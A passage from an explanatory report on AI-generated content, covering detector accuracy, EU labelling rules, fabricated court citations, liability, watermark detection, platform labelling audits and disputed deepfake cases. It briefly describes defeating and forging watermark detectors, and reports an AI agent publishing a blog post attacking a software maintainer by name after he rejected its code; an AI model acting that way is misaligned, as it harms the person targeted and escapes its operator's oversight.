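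Results outside the laboratory are less encouraging. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific papers, rarely classified real papers as "AI-polished", which surprised its developers. Their public demo now merges that class with human writing. Older detectors often mistook lightly polished human writing for AI-generated text. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a detector called GLTR flagged 7% of untouched human texts as AI-written, but 41% after GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" improvements. After similarly small edits by another model, the commercial detector GPTZero flagged 65%. A school or publisher that used such a tool to enforce a ban on AI-generated text would have punished many people who had only asked for corrections.

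Even an accurate score would not settle who is to blame for the recall article, because the score describes the whole text and the false statement is only a company name, a few words long.

### What counts as human review in the EU

Under Article 50, publishers in the EU can leave the AI label off text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. They do not have to measure how much AI contributed to the text.

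According to the European Commission, the person who checks the facts must have relevant knowledge and professional judgement about the subject. A publisher can also qualify through editorial control, if an editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that authority. An editorial policy or automated review is not enough. A site would therefore have to label articles that a second AI system reviewed and a person checked only for grammar. A civil protection agency would not have to label an AI-generated safety warning that an official had approved.

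Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and either a person or a company can hold it. The responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find, for example in a website's legal information. Readers then know whom to hold responsible, but they can't tell whether the review took place. An unlabelled article looks the same whether a person wrote it, an editor thoroughly checked an AI draft, or a publisher ignored the law.

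This makes records of the review important. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that a company will struggle to rely on an informal or undocumented review if anyone asks about it. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) suggests that companies be able to show who reviewed a text and against which policy. In the recall example, a note that the editor had compared every company name with the official notice would help the site justify leaving off the label. It would also help the wrongly named company argue that the editor had been careless.

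The exemption does not cover changes that AI makes after sign-off, even if the original text was properly reviewed. If a site's software automatically adds an AI-written summary, the publisher needs to either have someone check the summary or label it.

### Whether reviewers catch AI errors

Reviewers often accept wrong answers from AI, even in their own field. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, using suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

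The same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, about 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those who used it. In an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua with 181 recruiters, those advised by a better AI put in less effort than those advised by a worse one. Human review may therefore become less careful as AI makes fewer mistakes.

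None of these experiments involved news editors, and today's models are much better than GPT-4 was in 2023. But the results suggest that reading a fluent draft and waiting for something to look wrong is a poor way to find errors. An editor who checks each name against the recall notice would catch the error even if the draft seemed plausible.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a large public record of checks that failed or never happened. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according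 to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

By Vaquill's count, 587 of the database's US entries involve lawyers and 885 involve people representing themselves. Of the lawyers' cases, 158 record a payment, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Courts imposed a professional sanction, such as a suspension, in 116 of them. The database cannot show how often lawyers' checks fail, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many false citations went unnoticed.

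Courts have seldom had to establish which model invented a citation, because the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it. Only 117 of the 587 entries name a tool. In Fletcher v. Experian, decided in February 2026, the lawyer named two legal research products among her sources. The appeals court ordered her to pay $2,500 without determining which of them, if any, had produced the errors. It added that her penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

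Using a specialist tool does not excuse errors either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research products gave false or misleading answers 17–33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. The library also mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI.

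Like the recall article, a court filing may pass through several people. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. In Payne v. State, false citations got past both a prosecutor and a trial judge. Georgia's Supreme Court set aside the trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

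Training does not guarantee a proper check. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who headed his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, the lawyer deleted the quotation marks but did not correct his description of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not sanction the firm. Deleting the quotation marks would hardly count as a substantive review under the EU exemption.

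### A reading list, a government report and a chatbot

Outside the courtroom, responsibility has also usually fallen on whoever supplied or published the text. The table compares court filings with three well-known cases.

| Case | Who used the tool | Who published | Who paid | Did anyone have to prove which model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | A lawyer or litigant | Whoever signed the filing | Usually the signer | No, and it often remains unknown |
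| Summer reading list, 2025 | A freelance writer | Two US newspapers, through a syndicate | The writer lost the work, and one newspaper gave up revenue | No, the writer admitted using AI |
| Deloitte report, 2025 | Deloitte | An Australian government department | Deloitte, through a partial refund | No, Deloitte later named the model |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 | Air Canada | Air Canada | Air Canada | No |

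The reading list appeared in a supplement that the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer received from King Features, a syndicate owned by Hearst. Ten of the fifteen recommended books did not exist, although they were attributed to real authors. The Sun-Times newsroom had neither written nor checked the supplement. The newspaper said it would not charge subscribers for that edition, and King Features stopped working with the writer. Each company had relied on someone earlier in the chain to check the content. The EU exemption would not have covered the list, but it is debatable whether summer books are a matter of public interest that would require a label.

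Deloitte's report, which cost about A$440,000, examined a system for penalising welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing its use of GPT-4o through the department's licence, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The disclosure helped explain the errors, but Deloitte owed its client accurate work whichever model it had used.

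Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother died, that he could buy his tickets and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, so a company can be liable even if nobody reviewed the particular statement that caused the loss.

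### Defamation claims against OpenAI and Google

Some claimants have sued the companies behind the models. In Walters v. OpenAI, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and received a false answer that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised the claim was wrong and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, having seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

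Google's AI Overviews, which appear above ordinary search results, may be easier to challenge because they reach readers who did not choose to use a chatbot. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over statements in search results that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says that the attorney general never sued it and that customers cancelled contracts because of the claim. The activist Robby Starbuck also sued Google that year, over false allegations of sexual misconduct that he attributes to its AI.

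Identifying the defendant was easy in all three suits because each claimant sued the firm that ran the product where the statement appeared. The wrongly named company in the recall example would find it much harder to sue model A's provider. The company would need a copy of the original report to show that it already contained the error. Defamation also requires that a statement reach someone other than the person it concerns, and the provider could argue that its report went only to another program. The company might answer that the provider should have expected somebody to publish the report. It would face neither problem if it sued the news site.

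### The EU product liability directive

The EU's new product liability directive makes it easier to sue AI makers for certain kinds of harm. DLA Piper notes that member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

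The directive eases that burden by letting a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and requiring the court to presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model's developer could be liable along with the vendor of an agent built on it. Neither can reduce its liability to the injured person just because someone else, such as an editor, also contributed to the harm.

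However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised, but damage to reputation and purely financial losses do not. The wrongly named company therefore cannot claim under the directive.

A shopper who fell ill from food that should have been recalled would have a better claim, but the directive does not treat information as a product. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021, under the previous directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A publisher could rely on the same reasoning today. The shopper would have to argue that the AI system itself was defective, and courts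 will have to decide when a false statement is evidence of a defect.

### When there is nobody to hold responsible

The lawyers, newspapers, consultancy and airline in these cases were all easy to identify and locate, and they had money. If an anonymous account posts an invented accusation, the victim can ask a court to make the platform disclose who owns the account, but the owner may have given false details or live in another country. A watermark would not help much, because the marks Anthropic and OpenAI use do not identify the user.

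Other defendants are easy to find but cannot pay. In Charlotin's entries for late April 2026, people representing themselves usually received only a warning, while lawyers more often had to pay. A freelance writer with no savings could cost a food company millions in lost sales, and the company might win its case but recover almost nothing. It could try to sue the model's provider instead, but would have to prove which model was involved.

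Agents can also publish without anyone's approval. A business that runs one will probably be in much the same position as Air Canada, but private individuals run agents too, sometimes with little supervision. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name, and he could not tell who ran the agent. If he had found the operator and sued for defamation, he would still have had to show that the operator was at fault for a post that the agent may have written without being asked.

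## Detecting and labelling content where people see it

Most people who see the food-recall article have to decide whether to believe it, and the platform that receives the screenshot has to decide whether to label it. Neither has the original files or the editor's notes, so both depend on what a detector can find in the copy they have.

### Who can run which detector

By December 2026, anyone could check a picture or sound recording for some companies' marks, but few people could check a text. On 6 October, Google opened its SynthID Detector, which finds marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, to everyone who signs in (Rijo, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Apple will join soon, and people can also check files in Gemini, Search and Chrome. Meta and TikTok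 released public detectors over the summer, and EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union site, reviewed them.

| Detector | Who can use it | What it checks | Whose marks it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Anyone who signs in | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao |
| OpenAI's verification page | Anyone | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's text detector | Approved research institutions | Text | OpenAI |
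| Anthropic's Content Checker | Anyone | Signed metadata in files | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's text detector | Approved organisations | Text | Anthropic |
| Meta's detector | Anyone | Images, video, audio | Meta |
| TikTok's detector | Anyone, as a preview | Images, video | TikTok and its owner ByteDance's other tools |

OpenAI accepts applications for its text detector only from research, academic and similar institutions that study such detection. The EU Code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires companies to admit other verified experts too, such as fact-checkers, and lets companies restrict access only until more reliable methods exist. Anthropic admits these experts and some business customers that must check their own outputs. Under OpenAI's published terms, a fact-checker investigating the recall article could test the photograph but not the text.

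The Code also promises these experts unlimited free checks. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice of asking newsrooms and fact-checkers to apply for higher limits on automated checks of images, audio and PDFs, with no guarantee of approval.

Some detectors do not need a mark. Google offers businesses a service that examines images for telltale artefacts and noise patterns, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the service covers images from other popular models as well as Google's. Nvidia has a similar tool for video, aimed at broadcasters and moderators. EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demonstration version of Nvidia's tool.

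### Whether detectors should be public

Public detectors help readers, but they also let people trying to evade detection keep editing content until the detector no longer flags it. Susser and colleagues note that this can work even if the company keeps the detector's design secret. They cite researchers who called this problem the "detection dilemma", because a detector becomes less effective as more people can use it.

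People can also forge watermarks. Most AI watermarks use the same key for embedding and detection, so anyone who could download a company's detector could also put the company's watermark on other content. The company can avoid this by running the detector as an online service, which returns a result without revealing the key.

Google's portal is such a service. It limits the number of checks per day, bans bulk checks by software and keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. These limits slow down someone who needs hundreds of attempts, but not someone who needs three. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. EBU Spotlight found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen displaying a Google AI image. It also cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector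 missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

These failures weaken the case for keeping detectors secret, at least for pictures. If cropping an image can defeat a detector, people trying to evade it gain little from testing their edits on it, but secrecy would take away readers' only means of checking.

The case for restricting text detectors is stronger because their results are less reliable. OpenAI tested its text watermark in all 24 official EU languages at a false positive rate of 1%. Before the company strengthened the watermark in the weaker languages, the detector found it in anywhere from 42% of texts in Romanian to 69% in Spanish. At the Romanian rate, the detector would miss more than half of the ChatGPT texts that readers checked in that language.

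Checking a file also means giving it to the company, which matters if it came from a confidential source. The Code requires signatories to delete uploads immediately after the check, though they may keep minimal data for a limited time to prevent abuse. They must also offer a digitally signed copy of the result, so that a journalist can later prove what the detector found.

### Shared detection and the February 2027 deadline

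Each detector needs the key or neural network that matches its watermark. Google's detector therefore can't read Meta's watermark, Content Seal, and when it finds no watermark, that doesn't show whether Meta's tools made the content. Google's portal covers four companies only because the other three adopted Google's technology. Google announced in May that the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs was adopting it too, but the portal did not list ElevenLabs in October.

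Under the Code, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across companies. The Code also requires a shared detector to be open to any signatory, including small companies, and to work with other detectors. The portal is the closest thing to a shared detector so far, but it does not cover Meta, Anthropic or ByteDance and does not accept text. Two months before the deadline, no service covering most of the Code's 95 provider signatories appears to be running.

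The companies' choice of method will affect accuracy as well as convenience. If a shared service forwards every text to ten companies' detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, about 9.6% of unmarked texts (1 − 0.99^10) will produce at least one false match. A public signpost in the content that identifies which detector to use would avoid most of these errors, but it would have to survive the same edits as the watermark. Neither method would by itself let ordinary readers check text, because companies could still restrict who receives the answer.

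### How often platforms show a label

Few readers will visit a detector's website, so most will rely on the platform to label content. The platform has to receive the file with its mark intact, read the mark and then show a label.

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's video generator Sora and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many would not look. The same month, Indicator published a larger audit, for which it had put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

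Indicator ran another audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of what they received. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, or 14%, although its owner, Meta, made some of the tools used in the audit.

The result depended heavily on the combination of generator and platform. IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. Meta AI discloses AI generation in a standard photo-metadata field in the file's XMP header. The other platforms may have been checking only for C2PA manifests. If so, the disclosure was still in the file when it reached them, and they could fix the problem by reading that field too.

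These figures probably overstate how well labelling works for content that has passed through more steps. Indicator posted files it had generated itself, whereas the recall photograph passed through several programs and was then screenshotted. Both audits took place before the EU's duties began, and those duties do not require platforms to label content they only carry. California's duties for platforms start in January 2027, so an audit after that could test whether a legal obligation improves the results.

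The recall screenshot has no metadata left, so it would probably get no label on any of these platforms. If a platform did find the photograph's watermark and labelled the post, readers might think the label referred to the story. They would be right to distrust the story because its text contains an error, but the label would be based only on the photograph.

### What a match or a clean result justifies

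Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 items, of which 200,000 are AI-made. After the editing and copying on the way, its detector finds 60% of the AI-made items and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 120,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Not AI-made | 800 | 799,200 | 800,000 |
| Total | 120,800 | 879,200 | 1,000,000 |

A match raises the probability that an item is AI-made from 20% to over 99%. A clean result lowers it only to about 9%, because 80,000 of the 879,200 unflagged items are also AI-made.

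A match therefore justifies a label saying that AI was probably involved, but not one calling the content false. OpenAI warns that a match does not show how much of the content its tools generated, if any. A clean result justifies no label, because if the platform marked every unflagged item as authentic, it would be wrong about 80,000 of them.

The 800 false alarms are a tiny share of the flags, but each one flags something a person made without AI. These odds may be good enough for a label that the person can contest, but not for deleting the post or failing a student without other evidence.

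The share of flags that are wrong also depends on the setting. At a false positive rate of 1%, which OpenAI uses for text, the platform would raise 8,000 false alarms, and about 6% of its flags would be wrong. Where AI content is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as in the example by Phan and colleagues.

Image watermarks can do much better than 60%. Rijo reports that in Google DeepMind's own tests, a version of SynthID for outside partners detected 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging alterations tested, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that detection rate, the platform would miss only 560 of the 200,000 AI-made items. But this assumes that every item started with a mark the detector can read, and a sturdier watermark doesn't help detect images from tools that don't add one.

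People who act on a detector's result may not know its limits. Susser and colleagues imagine a professor who learns that an essay has a 68% likelihood of containing AI text and concludes too confidently that the student cheated. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that professors, hiring managers and courts do not read a company's help pages before relying on its detector.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

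Even accurate labels can have unwanted effects. In experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of the label "false". In a second experiment, Altay and Gilardi found that the effect arose because readers assumed AI had written the whole article.

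Labels seem to have less effect on persuasion. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The messages changed people's support for the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect persuasion, how accurate people found the message or their willingness to share it. These results may differ from Altay and Gilardi's because readers can judge an argument for themselves but have to take a headline on trust.

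Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found a similar limit for video. They showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants who had received a warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who had believed the warning.

Labels can also make unlabelled content seem more credible. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines but not others. People were willing to share about 30% of the false headlines when none carried a warning. When some did, people were willing to share 16% of the false headlines with warnings and 36% of those without. The increase disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, probably because people no longer took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story.

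A label saying that content is AI-made is weaker than a warning that a story is false, but it can have the same side effect. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested AI labels on images in 2025 with more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. The labels made people less likely to believe claims shown with AI images, whether the claims were true or false. Labelling AI images also made false claims more credible when they appeared with human-made images, which had no label.

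This is a serious problem for platforms that label only a third of their AI content, because the labels could make the other two thirds more convincing. But these were survey experiments, in which researchers asked people to look at each post. In a real feed, many people would not notice the label, which would weaken both its intended effect and its side effects. Platforms could also explain that a missing label means only that they found no mark.

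### Stigma, and measuring platforms as a whole

Altay and Gilardi's results support a common complaint that AI labels penalise legitimate use. Germani and Spitale argue that a single label reduces a complex process to a misleading either-or choice. They prefer a short statement of what the AI did and who checked the result. Such a statement could correct the assumption that AI did everything, but they accept that nobody could write one for each of billions of posts. They also support watermarks for detecting large-scale automated activity, such as bot networks.

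Susser and colleagues describe how Meta changed its labels in 2024 after users complained that the labels made photographs retouched with AI tools look entirely AI-generated.

In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick expects people hostile to any use of AI to use detectors to accuse reasonable users. He uses AI himself to review and edit his articles, but not to write them. For now, the public can't run Anthropic's or OpenAI's text detector, which limits such accusations. But Anthropic's list of eligible users includes educational organisations, and an accusation from a university can do more harm than one from a stranger online.

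The stigma objection is much weaker for deep fakes. Someone watching a realistic fake video of a politician needs to know that the event never happened, which matters more than any embarrassment to its maker. For text, the EU's exemption for human review spares many legitimate users from labelling their work, though the text still carries the hidden watermark.

Susser and colleagues would mostly stop using watermarks to judge single items. They would instead measure how much AI content a whole platform, university or scientific field receives, as in their comparison with wastewater testing. The platform can correct for its detector's errors:

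AI-made share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the example with a million items, the detector flags 12.08%, so the formula gives (12.08 − 0.1) / (60 − 0.1), or 20%, which is correct. The platform needs to know the detection rate, but not which items are AI-made. If it wrongly believed the rate was 80%, it would estimate the AI-made share at 15%, and if it believed the rate was 40%, at 30%. The method is therefore better at showing a trend than an exact share, and even the trend could mislead if people started editing AI text more heavily.

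This approach gives people less reason to remove watermarks, because nobody faces a penalty based on a single result. It also allows different remedies. A university that found a lot of AI-written coursework could change how it examines students instead of prosecuting individuals. A music service could publish the share of AI-generated songs in each genre or change what it recommends. Susser and colleagues also cite the main preprint server for computer science, which restricted survey and position papers because AI-written submissions were overwhelming its moderators. The server relied on an informal assessment, and watermarks could have given it better numbers.

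The preprint server's restriction applies equally to researchers who wrote their surveys without AI, so measuring groups does not remove the unfairness. A label at least concerns a specific item, and the item's author can contest it.

The proposal also depends on platforms' cooperation, because outsiders rarely have a representative sample of what a platform hosts. A music service that saves on royalties by streaming AI songs may not want to publish how many it has. Susser and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the risk that policymakers will measure AI content instead of deciding what to do about it. Measuring a whole platform also wouldn't help the company in the recall example, which needs people to stop believing one screenshot.

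## Cases in which the origin of an output was disputed

The company in the food-recall example would have to convince people where one article came from. Others have had to do the same for recordings, photographs and blog posts. When a court or regulator decided the dispute, emails, phone records and confessions usually mattered more than watermarks.

### Fake evidence at a school and in a courtroom

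In January 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The Banner, a local news site, reports that an Instagram account with more than 340,000 followers shared it. Eiswert denied making the remarks, but the school district temporarily removed him from the school.

Police asked two outside experts to examine the recording. One found signs of AI-generated speech that a person had edited afterwards, and the other concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together. Both thought it was fake, but neither could tell from the sound who had made it. Police found their suspect through network and email records. According to GZERO Media, they alleged that Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had searched for AI tools on the school's network and sent emails about the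 recording. They also said Darien had a motive, because Eiswert had been looking into his use of school money.

Darien avoided a trial over the recording by entering an Alford plea in April 2025, acknowledging the evidence without admitting guilt. A judge sentenced him to four months in jail. Newsday reports that prosecutors had originally charged him with theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness, but the plea covered only the misdemeanour of disrupting school operations. He could have committed the same offence with a recording made by a human impressionist. No watermark or signed metadata played a part in the case.

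In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs submitted fake evidence. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* says that they had no lawyer and submitted videos to support a request to win without a trial. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman in two of the videos spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a speaker normally would, and moved her mouth out of time with the words. EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, quotes the judge's comparison with another exhibit, which seemed to show the same witness, Geri Haas, in a real conversation. At a hearing in June 2025, the plaintiff Maridol Mendones said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them.

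Mendones tried to shift the blame for one video to Haas. According to eDiscovery Today (2025), Judge Kolakowski answered that the file's metadata named an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 as the camera, whereas Apple introduced its AI features only with iOS 18, and they needed an iPhone 15 Pro. Anyone can edit unsigned metadata, and Kolakowski relied on it only if it was accurate. But the metadata hurt the plaintiffs either way. If it was accurate, AI features on the phone could not explain the video, and if it was false, the exhibit contained a second falsehood.

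Kolakowski dismissed the lawsuit in September 2025 because, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, she thought a fine too light and a referral for prosecution too severe. In November she refused to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. The plaintiffs were responsible for what they submitted, just as lawyers are responsible for invented citations, so her decision did not depend on which tool had made the videos.

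### Real recordings that politicians called fake

In April 2023 an opposition politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu released two audio clips. A voice that sounded like the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, seemed to talk about corruption in the family that leads his party. The South First's *PTR responds* (2023) reports that he called the first clip "malicious, fabricated" and attached two technical analyses to his statement. Scroll.in's *Tamil Nadu minister says audio clips of him criticising DMK are fake* reports that after the second clip he shared three deepfake videos of other politicians, including Barack Obama and Donald Trump, to show how easily people could make them. The videos showed that a fake was possible but were not evidence about these recordings.

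Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, sent both clips to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a WITNESS service that connects journalists with forensic experts. The experts judged the second clip authentic but could not determine whether the first was. Thiaga Rajan maintained his denial. He moved from the finance ministry to the information technology ministry that May. No court or official inquiry decided whether the voice was his.

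The same service helped assess a recording attributed to the Sudanese militia leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. He was rumoured to be dead, and people online wondered whether AI had produced his voice. The analysis found that the recording was very likely authentic. Nobody had an obvious interest in calling it fake, but listeners doubted it because they already knew that voices could be cloned.

In September 2025, Donald Trump and his staff gave conflicting accounts of a video that showed someone throwing a black bag out of an upstairs window of the White House. A White House official told TIME that a contractor had been doing regular maintenance. Later that day, Trump told reporters that AI had probably made the video, because the windows were sealed. Newsday also quotes him as saying, more generally, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

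Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, found no watermark in the video and thought its shadows and motion were physically consistent. The missing watermark proved little, and the shadows and the official's statement were much stronger evidence. ABC News had not verified the video, and asked the White House why it had given two different answers.

The liar's dividend is the benefit someone gets from calling real evidence fake. It does not require AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives the example of Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes" years before cheap voice cloning, although experts had confirmed them. AI makes the excuse more plausible because listeners know that such recordings are now easy to fake.

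Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by falsely claiming that true reports of scandals are fake. Five survey experiments showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of politicians' scandals, with varying responses from the politician. Some false denials sought to make people less sure what was true, while others sought to rally supporters against the politician's opponents. Both kinds raised support for the politician, including among people who favoured the other party, and both did better than an apology or silence. They worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. In one experiment, a fact-check eliminated the benefit.

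On these results, Thiaga Rajan had more to gain from a denial than Trump did, although the comparison is loose because the study tested text and video, not audio alone. Schiff and colleagues also found that the denials did not reduce general trust in the media. But they ran their experiments before convincing AI video was widely available. If viewers trusted video because it was hard to fake, they are probably more likely to believe denials of it now.

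### Fake images exposed by a watermark

Watermarks became useful evidence in the second half of 2026, mainly for fact-checkers. In July, a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely. It was plausible because McConnell had gone into hospital in June and had hardly appeared in public since. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's watermark in the picture. The watermark had survived screenshots and sharing between platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

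In September, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used the same kind of watermark to link a picture of Britain's home secretary to OpenAI's tools. That month, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a supposed photograph of the German chancellor Friedrich Merz with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The earliest versions carried a Google watermark. They also showed case and document numbers that matched nothing in the US Justice Department's library of Epstein records, which would have exposed the picture even without the watermark. Looking for early versions is good practice because a watermark may disappear each time an image is passed on.

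Detectors that look for an AI style can contradict a watermark. In photographs that spread around the start of December, Trump seemed to be kissing his assistant Natalie Harp on a golf course. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, tried two such detectors. One rated a picture "93% real", and the other also classified it as real, with high confidence. A SynthID check found a watermark from OpenAI's tools, which is stronger evidence. Novak also notes that the woman plainly isn't Harp, so anyone who compared the two could tell that the caption was false without knowing whether AI had made the picture.

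The five politicians' images that Full Fact investigated in October raised doubts about Google's detector. Its wording, "made or edited" with AI, can be misunderstood even when the result is right, because someone who used AI to brighten a real photograph could honestly deny having faked it.

Asking a chatbot to run the check also produced contradictory results. In January, The Intercept (2026) used Google's Gemini to check a doctored photograph that the White House had posted, in which a woman appeared to be crying. The first answer was that Google's AI had altered it, and the third was that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini missed the watermark in a video if the user had first asked about an image without one. Lead Stories suspected that Gemini was mixing up the results of separate checks, and advised starting a new chat for each file. A disputed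 result should therefore come with a record of exactly which tool was used and how.

None of these fact-checks is known to have led to a penalty. As of 5 December 2026, no published court decision appears to rely on an AI watermark.

Disputes can also reach institutions that have no special forensic expertise. Full Fact's *Row over ‘Jimmy Savile’ banner images in Makerfield by-election* describes a 2026 British dispute over whether photographs of a banner were real. The local council received many complaints and said it would consider them under its code of conduct for elected members.

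### How American courts test disputed evidence

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that wants to use a recording in a US federal court needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to believe that the recording is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice is normally enough. Voice cloning makes such testimony less reliable, because an honest witness may mistake a cloned voice for the real one.

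The committee that maintains these rules has drafted a stricter test, Rule 901(c), for evidence that may be a deepfake. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out its two steps:

1. The party that objects must offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that somebody fabricated the item with generative AI. Simply calling it a deepfake does not count.
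2. If the objector does so, the party that wants to use the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Suppose the wrongly named company sues the news site and offers as evidence a recording of a phone call in which the freelance editor admits that nobody read the recall notice. The site says that someone cloned the editor's voice. Under the present rule, testimony from a colleague who recognises the voice could be enough to get the recording before the jury. Under the draft, the site would first need some evidence of cloning, such as phone records that show no call at that time. The company would then need stronger evidence than the colleague's testimony, such as the phone that made the recording. If the judge found the evidence evenly balanced, the jury would not hear the recording.

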